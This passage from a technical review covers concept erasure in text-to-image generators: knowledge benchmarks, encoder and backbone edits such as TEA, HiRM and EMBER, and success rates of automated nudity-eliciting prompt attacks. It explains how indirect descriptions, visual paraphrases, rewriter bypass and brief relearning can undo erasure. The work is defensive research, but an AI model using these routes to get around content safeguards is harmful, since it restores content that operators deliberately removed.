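The culture prompts are the most relevant to erasure because they ask for the kinds of things that people want removed. If realism and aesthetic quality both averaged 1 on these prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 earned about 27% of the available marks for consistency, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 41%, FLUX.1-dev 47% and Qwen-Image 67%. The assumption is rough, but these estimates suggest that many factual clues already work on Qwen-Image, while the T5 models still miss about half or more of the marks.

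WISE mostly tests prompts that require factual knowledge to interpret. A prompt can also refer to something indirectly by describing how it looks. This can work even with a weak encoder because the description names visual features the backbone can draw, as the Mario test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed. A generator with a low WISE score may therefore still draw a concept from a description of its appearance.

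### Why the scores don't isolate the encoder

Scores generally rise from CLIP to T5 to Qwen, but generators with the same encoder also differ widely. FLUX.1-dev scores 0.50 and FLUX.1-schnell scores 0.40 with the same two encoders. SDXL, which doesn't use T5, scores slightly higher than Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-schnell, which do. Niu and colleagues report 0.57 for HunyuanImage 3.0 and 0.73 for DeepGen 1.0, two newer systems that join a language model to a diffusion backbone.

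The generators also differ in the size and design of their backbones, their training images and the detail of their captions. Stable Diffusion 1.5's backbone has fewer than one billion parameters, FLUX.1's has about 12 billion and Qwen-Image's has about 20 billion. A larger backbone trained on more captioned images could learn more links between clues and objects without help from the encoder.

Niu and colleagues checked several other possible causes. Their checks show that the ranking is reliable but don't explain it. Generating all images at the same resolution only swapped two neighbouring models, and five random seeds gave similar results. Replacing GPT-4o with another judge left the ranking almost unchanged but changed the scores. With a small Gemini model as judge, Qwen-Image fell from 0.62 to 0.50 and its lead over FLUX.1-dev shrank from 0.12 to 0.07.

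A fairer comparison could use the 27 models that Wang, Ge and colleagues trained with the same U-Net design and data. Their published scores cover complex prompts, but not prompts that describe something without naming it. Running the culture prompts from WISE on these models would need no further training and would show how much of Qwen-Image's lead a language model alone can provide.

A second experiment could show where the inference takes place by encoding clues as the averaged word vectors of Spingarn and colleagues. These vectors contain nothing that the encoder inferred from the whole sentence, so if a generator still drew the Sydney Opera House from a clue, the backbone must have made the connection. If the score dropped sharply, the encoder's contribution would be essential for such prompts.

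### What happens when the clue becomes a name

Rewriting the prompts to state the answer distinguishes failures to draw the target from failures to infer what it is. On the culture prompts, this raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's score from 0.44 to 0.78. Its backbone could already draw many of the targets, but the model didn't infer them from the original wording. Qwen-Image gained almost as much, from 0.62 to 0.91, so even with a strong language model as encoder, many requests fail because the model doesn't infer the target from the clue.

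The rewriting instructions gave GPT-4o a written explanation of each answer, so the experiment doesn't show how well a chat model solves the clues. For some scientific prompts, GPT-4o also described the expected picture in detail instead of just supplying a name, so part of the gain may come from clearer instructions to the image generator.

Rewriting helped with 56.8% of the originally difficult culture prompts but only 14.9% of the originally difficult physics prompts. These shares depend on the threshold for "difficult", but the contrast makes sense. Once a prompt says "carnation", the backbone only has to draw a familiar flower, whereas a candle in space requires a picture unlike almost anything in the training data. Erased concepts are usually more like the carnation, since a concept is worth erasing only if the backbone can draw it.

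BAGEL, a model that handles both text and images, provides the clearest evidence that a system can contain the facts a prompt calls for without using them in its images. It scored 0.52 when it generated images directly from the original prompts and 0.70 when it first wrote out its reasoning. On the culture prompts, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.76. BAGEL received no outside help, so the facts it used were already in its weights. Writing them out put them in a form that the image-making part could use.

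Kou and colleagues did something similar with Qwen-Image. They had the model's text encoder, Qwen2.5-VL, reason about the request and write a better prompt, which they then encoded for the backbone. The table shows their results on WISE.

| Version of Qwen-Image | All prompts | Culture |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Encoder rewrites the prompt, no extra training | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Encoder trained to reason and rewrite | 0.74 | 0.76 |
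| Encoder and backbone then trained together | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The increase from 0.61 to 0.74 came without any change to the backbone. The training used 7,000 prompts with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5, so it may have taught the encoder some new facts as well as how to reason about a prompt. Even so, the result suggests that clues fail on Qwen-Image in large part because of how the encoder's knowledge reaches the backbone.

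The result also shows that moderate edits to a language-model encoder need not break the generator. Kou and colleagues changed the encoder's weights, and the unchanged backbone could still use its output. The higher scores are better evidence of this than their two-dimensional plot, in which the vectors from before and after training overlap. The plot is weak evidence because such plots discard most of the detail.

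### EruDiff: teaching the backbone to read clues

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) address the same gap in *EruDiff* without changing the encoder. They argue that diffusion models organise implicit prompts, which need a fact to interpret, chaotically compared with explicit prompts, which say what to draw. They attribute this to the training data, because facts about the world appear mainly in text, while image captions mostly describe visible things. Their evidence for this diagnosis is indirect, since it comes from the poor pictures that implicit prompts produce and the improvement after their training, rather than from measuring how the model arranges the two kinds of prompt internally.

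EruDiff trains on pairs of prompts and needs no photographs. One pair joins a clue about a Chinese monkey with a blue face and golden fur to the name "Golden Snub-nosed Monkey". A frozen copy of the generator receives the name, while the copy in training receives the clue. The goal is for the clue to produce the same distribution of images as the name. At noise level $t$, the training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{impl},t}\,\big\|\,p_{\text{expl},t}\big)$$

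where $p_{\text{impl},t}$ is the distribution of noisy images that the clue produces and $p_{\text{expl},t}$ is the one that the name produces. The gradient depends on the difference between two scores, which are the directions in which a noisy image becomes more probable under each distribution:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(s_{\text{expl}}(x_t,t)-s_{\text{impl}}(x_t,t)\big)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}\Big]$$

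Here $x$ is the image that the model in training produces from the clue, $x_t$ is the same image with noise added, and $\theta$ is the weights in training. Each step therefore pushes the clue's image towards pictures that are likely for the name under the frozen copy. Training changes only small matrices added to the backbone's attention layers.

When Guo and colleagues trained the model only on such pairs, teaching it that Einstein's favourite instrument was the violin made its pictures of Einstein worse. They therefore spend 20% of the training steps on prompts whose meaning should stay the same. Half of these are explicit prompts, and half are nouns taken from the clues, such as "Albert Einstein".

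After training on 10,000 pairs, FLUX.1-dev's score rose from 0.50 to 0.64 on WISE and from 0.48 to 0.66 on the culture prompts. It then scored slightly higher than the original Qwen-Image while still using T5 and CLIP, so a better backbone can make up for an older encoder on this test.

EruDiff raised FLUX.1-dev's score on Science-T2I, a separate test of scientific prompts, from 23.31 to 33.70. Having GPT-4o rewrite the prompts instead raised it to 32.90. Without EruDiff's second stage, which trains the model away from its own poor images, FLUX.1-dev scored 31.99, slightly less than with rewriting. Qwen-Image scored 35.43 with the full method and 34.52 with rewriting. Teaching the backbone to interpret a clue thus had nearly the same effect as giving it the answer in words.

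The WISE gain may be somewhat inflated. Guo and colleagues based their training categories on the benchmark's, and the fact about Einstein's violin is also an example in WISE. The model could have learned the answers to any test questions whose facts also appear in the training pairs. Improvement on the other questions must draw on knowledge that was already in the encoder or the backbone, since training on one clue can't teach the answer to an unrelated one. Guo and colleagues don't report results for the two groups separately.

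The method has two consequences for erasure, neither of which this work tested. Fine-tuning the backbone can open indirect routes that were closed when the generator was assessed, even if the encoder never changes. The same training might also help with erasure, because its target is whatever the frozen copy draws for the name. If that copy had already lost the Eiffel Tower, training would teach descriptions of the tower to produce the same replacement as its name.

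### Newer tests of world knowledge

Later benchmarks also show that generators often fail on such prompts, but they provide less evidence about encoders. *Beyond Words and Pixels* (2025) tested 17 models on 1,100 prompts about implicit knowledge and physical cause and effect, and found limitations in all of them. According to *World-To-Image* (2025), Commonsense-T2I found a large gap between generated images and ordinary expectations, and WorldGenBench found that newer systems such as GPT-4o reasoned better than diffusion models.

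*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,622 narrow test cases covering 240 pieces of knowledge, along with 550 open-ended ones. It breaks each case into questions about what the picture must contain, and a narrow case passes only if the picture satisfies every required question. The judge, a Gemini model, agreed with human annotators on 94.5% of individual questions and 88.1% of whole cases.

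Nano Banana 2 ranked first in the test, while Midjourney V7 produced attractive images with weak factual accuracy. The developers of these commercial systems haven't published which text encoders they use, so the ranking can't show what a particular encoder contributes.

Yu and colleagues also rewrote the prompts for 240 cases to state the relevant facts. The pass rate rose from 27.1% to 40.8%, so most cases still failed. Many KnowVis cases call for diagrams, formulas or labels, which are hard to draw even with full instructions.

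The most striking result deserves little weight. The pass rate doubled from 33.3% to 66.7% on prompts that require the model to recall an unstated fact, but if each of the 240 cases counts once, the published rates are consistent only if this group contained three cases. The doubling would then reflect one more successful picture.

### Languages

A clue can work only if the generator can interpret its language. Google trained T5 on web pages filtered to keep English text. The original model was also trained to translate into German, French and Romanian, but version 1.1, which FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 use, was trained without those tasks. Gemma 2 was also trained mainly on English. Qwen2.5 supports Chinese, English and more than two dozen other languages, and Qwen3 supports over 100.

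These differences suggest that translation offers more ways to request an erased concept on Qwen-Image than on FLUX.1, but this also depends on the backbone, which learned from encoded captions in a few languages. A Polish prompt works only if the encoder gives it vectors similar to those of the training captions.

Published scores are of little use for comparing how well generators make inferences from prompts in different languages. Each KnowVis case has a Chinese and an English prompt, but Yu and colleagues tested each model in the language that suited it best, and they warn against treating the results as a comparison of languages. About 41% of the culture prompts in WISE have non-Western subjects, but knowledge of a Thai symbol doesn't show that a model understands Thai.

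### Prompt rewriting before the encoder

Many systems, including Qwen-Image-2.0, now use a separate language model to expand short requests before they reach the encoder. *Unified Thinker* (2026) trains a planning model to turn the request into a structured description for the generator. The planner is meant to work with different generators, though the results depend on which one is used. Planning also takes additional time and computation.

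The rewriter's effect on an erased generator depends on what it writes. If it turns "the tower on the Champ de Mars" into "the Eiffel Tower", it replaces a clue that the edit may have missed with the name that the edit targets, which makes the request easier to block. If it instead describes a tall iron lattice tower with four arched legs, it gives the backbone the visual details without the name, and name-based edits handle that kind of prompt worst.

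The difference can be large. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of clues work on the unedited generator and that 90% of those still work after the edit, so the leak is 36%. If a rewriter supplies the tower's name for 80% of the clues, and the edited generator draws the tower for 5% of named requests, the leak falls to about 11%. If the rewriter instead writes a visual description for the same 80%, and those descriptions produce the tower 81% of the time after the edit, the leak rises to 72%. Researchers should therefore test an erased generator with its rewriter both on and off.

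A rewriter can make erasure less effective even when it names the concept, because it usually adds a scene, lighting and other objects. Pham and colleagues found that ESD worked much less well on prompts with a scene than on the concept's name alone. An edit that works on short test prompts may therefore work less well behind a rewriter.

The operator of an online service that rewrites prompts can also search the text of the expanded prompt for the concept's name before the generator starts, or instruct the rewriter to replace it. This doesn't protect a generator whose weights are public, because a user can skip the rewriter or use a different one.

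In the design by Kou and colleagues, the same model rewrites and encodes the prompt, so an encoder edit could affect both how it interprets the clue and how it encodes the prompt it has written. If the edited model could still identify the clue as the Eiffel Tower but the edit had changed the vectors for that name, the rewritten prompt would lead to an image of the replacement. If the edit removed the model's knowledge of the name but not of the tower's appearance, the model might write a description instead.

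## Experiments that erase in the text encoder

Researchers have tested encoder edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on generators that combine CLIP with T5. Most tests concern nudity, because prompt sets and image detectors already exist for it. Tests on painters, objects and celebrities mostly use prompts that name the concept.

### How TEA retrains the encoder

TEA is designed to meet the condition in the concept risk bound, which is that the encoder's output should not reveal whether a prompt is a request for the concept. Farashah and colleagues used a chat model to write 50 prompts containing the concept and five matching anchor prompts for each, for a total of 250 pairs. For a landmark, a pair might be "a musician in front of the Eiffel Tower" and "a musician in front of a bridge".

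Training then repeats three steps:

1. The encoder processes the concept prompts and the anchor prompts, producing a vector $h_t$ for each token.
2. A discriminator, which is a small two-layer network, takes one vector at a time and outputs $D(h_t)$, its estimate of the probability that the vector came from a concept prompt. An update makes the discriminator better at telling the two kinds apart.
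3. With the discriminator fixed, an update to the encoder makes the discriminator worse at this.

Writing $c$ for concept prompts and $a$ for anchors, the discriminator minimises

$$L_D=-\operatorname*{mean}_t\,\log D(h_t^{c})-\operatorname*{mean}_t\,\log\big(1-D(h_t^{a})\big)$$

and the encoder's adversarial loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\operatorname*{mean}_t\,\log\big(1-D(h_t^{c})\big)$$

The averages exclude padding tokens. If the discriminator gives a concept prompt's token a probability of 0.9, that token adds 2.3 to the encoder's loss. At 0.5, which is chance level, the token adds 0.69.

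To limit drift in the anchors, the preservation loss compares each anchor token's vector with the one that the original encoder gave it:

$$L_{\text{pres}}=\operatorname*{mean}_t\Big(1-\cos\big(h_t^{a},\,h_t^{a,\text{orig}}\big)\Big),\qquad L_{\text{enc}}=\lambda_{\text{adv}}L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_{\text{pres}}L_{\text{pres}}$$

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the adversarial weight is 0.5 and the preservation weight is 1. Across six combinations of the two weights, the average attack success rate was between 0.4% and 5.0%, so the result doesn't depend on these exact weights.

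The discriminator compares concept prompts with anchors from the current encoder. When Farashah and colleagues used the original encoder's anchor vectors instead, the discriminator stayed accurate throughout training and the encoder learned little from it.

The anchors define what counts as safe during training but don't specify a replacement, whereas UCE maps the erased name to a chosen anchor. To test this, Farashah and colleagues made a second set of anchors by deleting the concept's words without adding a substitute. The average attack success rate rose only from 1.1% to 2.5%. A version of TEA for landmarks would therefore suppress the Eiffel Tower without letting the editor choose exactly what replaces it.

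On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, each of the three encoders trains with its own discriminator for two passes through the pairs. Each CLIP encoder trains on batches of 32 pairs and receives about 16 updates, while T5 trains on batches of 8 and receives about 64. Farashah and colleagues report a training time of about five seconds.

### Attack success rates on three generators

The main test uses three sets of prompts (MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D) that automated searches produced to make generators draw nudity. Whether an image counts as a success depends on NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts. The table gives the average success rate over the three sets, in per cent, from tests by Farashah and colleagues.

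| Method | What it changes | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 92.6 | 42.8 | 66.2 |
| TEA | Encoder weights | 1.1 | 7.5 | 24.5 |
| DES | Encoder weights | 1.2 | 24.9 | 31.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | Encoder weights | 1.4 | – | – |
| Safe-CLIP | Encoder weights | 56.0 | – | – |
| SAFREE | Vectors at run time | 55.6 | 25.1 | – |
| ESD | Backbone weights | 32.6 | – | – |
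| UCE | Backbone weights | 43.4 | – | – |

Stable Diffusion 3.5 starts at less than half the rate of version 1.4 (43.3% against 93.2% on the MMA prompts), and Farashah and colleagues don't explain why. One likely reason is that Esser and colleagues filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 3, and the data for version 3.5 was probably filtered similarly. Another is that the searches behind such prompts have mostly targeted early Stable Diffusion models, so a prompt tuned to one CLIP encoder may have little effect on T5.

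The prompts also differ between the columns. The published percentages for version 1.4 are consistent with sets of 107 Ring-A-Bell prompts and 272 P4D prompts, while those for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are consistent with 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts and 121 P4D prompts. This may explain part of the difference in starting rates.

Because the starting rate is lower, the share of original successes that survive an edit is more informative than the final rate. TEA left 1.2% of these successes on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 17.5% on version 3.5. DES, which also retrains the encoder, left 1.3% on version 1.4 and 58% on version 3.5. Good results on a CLIP model are therefore weak evidence of how well an encoder edit will work once T5 is involved.

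Farashah and colleagues did no training for FLUX.1-dev. It uses one of Stable Diffusion 3.5's two CLIP models and the same T5-XXL, so they loaded the edited copies into it. The average fell from 66.2% to 24.5%, leaving 37% of the original successes. The edits transferred, but their effect was much weaker than on the generator for which the encoders were trained. Plausibly, the two backbones learned to draw the concept from different regions of the conditioning, so an encoder edit can move a prompt out of one backbone's region but leave it inside the other's.

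The average also makes the FLUX result look worse because it gives the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, on which TEA did worst (48.1%), the same weight as the 1,000 MMA prompts. If every prompt counted equally, the rate on FLUX would be about 15%.

#### Ordinary prompts, painters and celebrities

Farashah and colleagues also ran 4,703 prompts from real users, most of which weren't written as attacks on a safety measure. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA cut the number of body parts the detector found by more than 99%, to eight.

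For painters, the experiments used LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, to compare the images for "Van Gogh" prompts with the original model's images. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the distance was 0.46 for TEA, 0.41 for SAFREE and 0.40 for DES. A large distance shows that the images changed, but it doesn't prove that the style has gone. The published sample prompts all use the painter's name, so they don't test whether a description such as "the Dutch painter of *The Starry Night*" still produces the style.

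The celebrity experiments erased one, five or ten people at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A face classifier then recognised the erased people in fewer than 1% of images. This test has a weakness, because it counts an image without a face as a success. After ESD, between 66% and 74% of the images for erased celebrities contained a detectable face, compared with at least 96.8% after TEA. Part of ESD's apparent success therefore comes from images without a detectable face.

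### False positives on FLUX

When Farashah and colleagues looked at the FLUX images that still counted as successes after TEA, they found clothed people whose shoulders, midriffs and upper chests NudeNet had flagged. They then scored the same images with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to rate images against a safety policy, and counted only those it rated unsafe for sexual content or nudity.

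| Prompt set | NudeNet, unedited | NudeNet, after TEA | LlavaGuard, unedited | LlavaGuard, after TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.9% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.2% | 48.1% | 46.8% | 16.5% |
| P4D | 58.7% | 13.2% | 20.7% | 0.8% |

TEA scores better under the second judge, but the baseline drops even more. The MMA prompts succeed on the unedited FLUX model in 67.9% of cases according to the first judge and 11.5% according to the second, so most of the successes the first judge reports on this set may be false positives. Farashah and colleagues suggest that FLUX's sharper, more photographic skin triggers a body-part detector more easily.

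LlavaGuard could also miss real cases, and without human labels we can't tell which judge is more accurate. Farashah and colleagues didn't score DES with LlavaGuard, so TEA's lead over DES on FLUX was measured only with the detector they found unreliable there. The lead was smallest on the MMA prompts, at 12.2% against 13.0%.

A similar error could affect the erasure of a landmark. A detector for the Eiffel Tower might respond to any lattice mast and so count a successful edit as a leak. Its error rate would also vary between generators, because each draws lattice masts differently.

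### Aligning every token and testing every layer

TEA aligns the vectors of all the tokens in a prompt, including words that both prompts in a pair share, such as "musician". To test whether this matters, Farashah and colleagues marked by hand the tokens that carried the concept in each training prompt and applied the adversarial loss only to those. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average attack success rate rose from 1.1% to 11.8%. Nearly all of the increase came from the MMA prompts, for which the rate rose from 1.2% to 28.3%. The rate for Ring-A-Bell stayed at zero.

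Farashah and colleagues attribute this to attention, which passes information about the concept to other words in the prompt. If an edit ignores those words, the backbone can still get information about the concept from them. Another explanation is that aligning every token changes the encoder more. The version limited to the concept's own tokens did less damage to ordinary images, which is consistent with a weaker edit. Raising the adversarial weight in that version until it did as much damage as the every-token version would distinguish between the two explanations.

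They ran this test only on CLIP. They expect information about the concept to spread further in T5, although evidence from Spingarn and colleagues and from *Padding Tone* suggests the opposite. Repeating the comparison on T5 would show whether editing a name's own tokens is enough there.

Aligning every token also helps with indirect prompts. Farashah and colleagues point out that a sentence can define a concept even when no single token carries it. In "the iron tower built for the 1889 exhibition in Paris", for example, no single token refers to the Eiffel Tower. A method that needs marked tokens can't train on such a prompt, but TEA can if the prompt is among the 250 pairs.

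#### Separability by layer

The second analysis, also on the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, used the linear classifiers that estimate the divergence in the risk bound. In the original encoder, a classifier could separate concept prompts from anchors at every layer. After TEA, they were harder to separate at every transformer layer, especially the last ones. This makes sense because TEA trains the whole encoder except its table of starting vectors. Small changes in each layer add up, and the discriminator receives only the final output.

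DES reduced the separability less than TEA did, although the two had almost the same attack success rate on this model (1.2% and 1.1%). The classifier's accuracy therefore poorly predicts how often the concept returns. The backbone may not use some of the differences that a classifier finds.

### HiRM and the puzzle of an untouched T5

While TEA changes every layer of every encoder, *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) changes only the first of CLIP's 12 blocks. It builds on the finding by Basu, Zhao and colleagues that repairing this block restores a concept, and on Diff-QuickFix, the edit based on that finding.

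Diff-QuickFix worked less well for nudity than for objects and styles. On 931 test prompts, the share of images with nudity fell from 24.8% to 7.1%. Lee and colleagues then pushed the first block's output for the concept towards random vectors, which lowered the share to 0.75% but badly damaged ordinary images. They suggest that the "bag of concepts" that Toker and colleagues found in early layers contains components that many concepts share, so randomizing them for one concept damages others.

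Their method, High-Level Representation Misdirection (HiRM), therefore separates the weights that change from the place where the loss applies. The loss looks at the output of the *last* block, but only the first block's weights may change:

$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert h_t^{(\text{last})}-c\,\hat r_t\big\rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of token positions, $\hat r_t$ is a random vector of length 1 and $c$ is a strength, set to 500. A second version, HiRM-S, replaces the random vectors with those of another prompt, such as a prompt for a plain photograph when the target is a painting style. The loss gradient passes back through the frozen later blocks, so the first block learns changes that make the final representation wrong. Applying the loss at the last block gave a much better balance than applying it at any of the first three.

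On a benchmark with 51 test styles and 20 objects, a classifier failed to find the erased style in 95.5% of images when erasure used random targets and in 96.2% with HiRM-S. For objects, the figures were 93.2% and 96.2%. Every test prompt names an object "in" a named style, so the benchmark contains no paraphrases. Since HiRM also trains on bare names, there is little reason to expect the first block to respond to a description that uses different words.

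#### Transfer to FLUX

Lee and colleagues put the edited CLIP encoder into FLUX.1-dev and left T5 alone. The detector's success rate fell from 88.4% to 37.9% on their shortest set of Ring-A-Bell prompts, from 25.4% to 9.7% on MMA, and from 4.5% to 3.2% on prompts from real users. Diff-QuickFix, which also edits only CLIP, transferred less well, with rates of 57.9%, 12.2% and 4.4% on the same three sets.

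The result is surprising because FLUX uses CLIP only for the pooled vector. It combines this vector with the signal for the current denoising step and uses the result to rescale activations throughout the backbone. In simplified form, an activation $x$ becomes

$$x' = (1+\gamma)\,x+\beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ depend on the pooled vector and the step. The same $\gamma$ and $\beta$ apply to every position in the picture, so the vector can influence the general character of an image but can't place an object in it.

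Lee and colleagues offer no mechanism for the transfer. One possibility is that the pooled vector has more influence on the image when T5's encoding is ambiguous. Garbled prompts from an automated search may produce such an encoding, while CLIP's pooled vector still indicates nudity. Changing that vector would then lead the backbone to generate something more ordinary. The smaller effect on real users' prompts is consistent with this, though those prompts rarely produced nudity to begin with.

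Alternatively, HiRM may give the backbone a pooled vector unlike any in its training, which would disturb the picture without specifically removing the concept. Lee and colleagues report that scenes and backgrounds mostly survived in the published examples, which is evidence against a large disturbance.

Both explanations predict that the method would have little effect on the prompt "a musician in front of the Eiffel Tower" in FLUX, because the T5 vectors clearly specify the landmark and leave the backbone no ambiguity to resolve. Lee and colleagues tested FLUX only on nudity, so this prediction remains untested. A direct test would give FLUX the original T5 vectors for the tower prompt together with the pooled vector of the bridge prompt. If the tower still appeared, no CLIP edit could remove it.

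The same swap would help interpret TEA's result on FLUX, where both encoders had changed. Most of TEA's effect probably comes from T5, but HiRM's result shows that CLIP could account for some of it, and neither study edited T5 alone.

The two papers also report different nudity rates for the unedited FLUX.1-dev on MMA prompts, 25.4% in Lee and colleagues and 67.9% in Farashah and colleagues, although both used NudeNet with the same threshold on this set. They may have counted different body parts or generated the images with different settings. HiRM's lower final rate (9.7%, against 12.2% for TEA) therefore doesn't show that it is the better method. Relative to the unedited model in its own paper, HiRM reduced the rate by 62% and TEA by 82%.

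#### Combining an encoder edit with a backbone edit

Editing both the encoder and the backbone can block more attacks than editing the backbone alone. On FLUX, the shortest Ring-A-Bell prompts had a 29.5% success rate against EraseAnything, a backbone method built for that model. Adding HiRM's encoder lowered the rate to 3.2%. For ESD, it lowered the rate from 41.1% to 12.6%. But when Lee and colleagues added HiRM to CA, a backbone method that redirects a concept to a more general one, the success rate on MMA rose from 3.2% to 4.4%.

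### Other ways to retrain the encoder

AdvUnlearn trains the encoder to resist prompts that an optimiser keeps improving during training. This search makes training slow, and Farashah and colleagues put it at about 15 hours, compared with about 90 seconds for DES. DES needs a lot of memory, though, because it stores a large codebook of vectors that it uses to decide where to map unsafe prompts.

Safe-CLIP also retrains the CLIP encoder, using a large synthetic set of unsafe examples, but its attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was still 56.0%, worse than the backbone edits ESD and UCE. Farashah and colleagues conclude that methods working in the text encoder are more robust, but Safe-CLIP is an exception in their table. The choice of training prompts and loss seems to matter at least as much as which network the method changes.

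#### ClipOut

TEA needs anchors, and AdvUnlearn needs a search. ClipOut, the method of Liu and Mu, in *Removing Concepts from Text-to-Image Models with Only Negative Samples*, needs only a prompt that names the concept. It takes the prompt's vector $z$ from the encoder and makes many copies, setting a random selection of the numbers in each copy to zero. Contrastive training normally pulls such copies together, because they represent the same thing. ClipOut pushes them apart. With $m_i$ for the random mask of copy $i$, the loss reduces roughly to

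$$\min\;\mathbb{E}_{m_i,m_j}\big[\operatorname{sim}(z\odot m_i,\;z\odot m_j)\big]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number and sim is their similarity. The encoder's weights change until the concept's vector no longer resembles itself.

Two masked copies of one vector agree in sign wherever both are non-zero, so their cosine similarity can't fall below zero, and they can't tend towards opposite directions as Liu and Mu describe. The loss can instead fall if the vector becomes concentrated in a few numbers. Suppose the mask keeps each number half the time. If $z$ is spread evenly over many numbers, two copies have a similarity of about 0.5. If nearly all of $z$ is in one number, that number remains in both copies only a quarter of the time, and the average similarity falls to about 0.25. Either way, the encoder loses the concept's original vector, and nothing in the method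 controls what replaces it.

Liu and Mu taught generators a new person under an invented name and then erased that person with ClipOut. Afterward, a face detector found no face in 80% to 95% of images for the erased name, depending on how the generator had learned the person. Liu and Mu count this as success because the detector still found faces for general prompts in most cases. Under the standard used in TEA's celebrity tests, it would be over-erasure, because the erased name should produce a picture of some other person. Liu and Mu's tests also can't include descriptions of the person, because the encoder never linked the invented name to any facts.

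### Changing the vectors at run time

Another group of methods leaves the encoder's weights alone and alters its output for each prompt. SAFREE, as Lee and colleagues describe it, looks for the unwanted concept among the prompt's vectors and steers them away from the region associated with it by orthogonal projection. In the simplest case, with one unwanted direction $u$ of length 1, the projection is

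$$e'=e-(u\cdot e)\,u$$

so the new vector $e'$ has no component along $u$. The method requires no training, but Farashah and colleagues found that it makes generation take about 1.5 times as long. It left 55.6% of attacks successful on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 25.1% on version 3.5, or about 60% of the original successes on each. SAFREE therefore transferred to a generator with T5 without losing strength, though it had little to lose.

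A projection removes only what lies along the chosen direction. If T5 represents a description of the Eiffel Tower along different directions from the name "Eiffel Tower", subtracting the name's direction leaves the description in place.

*SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by using the partly denoised image as well as the prompt. At each denoising step, a small classifier takes the prompt's vectors and this image and predicts whether the generation is heading towards the unwanted concept. If it is, a second network computes a change to the vectors. Separate parts of this network determine which tokens to alter, the direction of the change and its strength for each token.

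In principle, the classifier could catch an indirect prompt that a check of the text alone would miss. "The tower on the Champ de Mars" contains no suspicious word, but after some steps the image may show four arched iron legs. The redirection would still be difficult, because the network would have to choose which of several harmless words to change. Liu and colleagues report that their module can be transferred between compatible versions of Stable Diffusion. The module takes the prompt's vectors as input, so a generator with a different encoder would need a newly trained one.

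They also compared seven earlier methods for Stable Diffusion and classed only AdvUnlearn, the one that edits the text encoder, as reusable on compatible versions without new training. The other six depend on the weights of a particular U-Net.

### Unlearning in the language models that serve as encoders

The experiments above edit CLIP or T5. For decoder-LLM encoders, the closest evidence comes from research on removing knowledge from chat models. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) reports such experiments on chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Lumina-Image 2.0 uses Gemma-2-2B as its text encoder, and HiDream-I1 uses Llama 3.1 8B as one of its four.

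They erased 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and Valentine's Day, and tested the models by having them either write an answer or choose from four options, where guessing scores 25%. They then trained the models briefly on a few paragraphs about the erased concept and repeated the multiple-choice test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama.

| Method | Written answers | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after relearning |
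|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 84.4 | – |
| RMU | 4.2 | 22.8 | 70 |
| CRISP | 4.8 | 36.9 | 76 |
| RMU with EMBER | 8.1 | 22.2 | 47 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 10.8 | 26.9 | 52 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 6.7 | 29.1 | 35 |

RMU pushes the model's hidden states for texts about the concept towards random vectors. CRISP finds internal features that respond to the concept and trains the model to suppress them. After either method, Llama could hardly write a correct answer about the concept, but after CRISP it still picked the right multiple-choice option more often than chance. The gap was wider on Gemma, where RMU cut correct written answers to 7.3% but left multiple-choice accuracy at 43.4%, so some of the knowledge was still usable.

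Image generation may resemble a multiple-choice question or a written-answer question, depending on the prompt. A prompt that says "Eiffel Tower" supplies the concept, as a list of options does, so the encoder only has to represent it. A prompt that describes it as the tower on the Champ de Mars requires the encoder to recall which tower that is, as a written answer does, unless the backbone makes the link itself. In a decoder-LLM encoder, methods that suppress written answers might therefore stop indirect descriptions from producing the concept, while its name still could. This is an inference, because Suslik and colleagues tested answers and generated no images.

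More seriously, relearning from a few paragraphs raised RMU's accuracy on Llama from 22.8% back to 70%, which means the edit had hidden most of the knowledge without destroying it. HiRM borrows its random targets from RMU, so it may share this weakness. Farashah and colleagues say their tests of TEA do not cover relearning.

#### Editing the starting vectors

EMBER, the method that Suslik and colleagues propose, addresses relearning by editing the table of starting vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. Most other methods leave this table unchanged, and TEA freezes it. EMBER takes the vectors of tokens that appear in texts about the concept and in ordinary texts, and approximates each one as a sum of shared features $z_i$ with weights $Y_{i,t}$. A score and a language model pick out the set $F$ of features that belong to the concept. The edit then subtracts these features:

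$$e_t\leftarrow e_t-\delta\sum_{i\in F}Y_{i,t}\,z_i$$

Here $\delta$ sets the strength. For any concept, only a few dozen tokens change on Gemma and at most 174 on Llama. Adding EMBER to RMU lowered Llama's accuracy after relearning from 70% to 47%. Combining EMBER with SNMF, which edits the model's feed-forward layers, lowered it to 35%.

The edit can separate two meanings of one token. After the edit erased Harry Potter, Gemma still answered a question about Prince Harry correctly but didn't recognise the fictional character. This separation would help when erasing a landmark with "tower" in its name, since the word also occurs in requests for the Tower of London.

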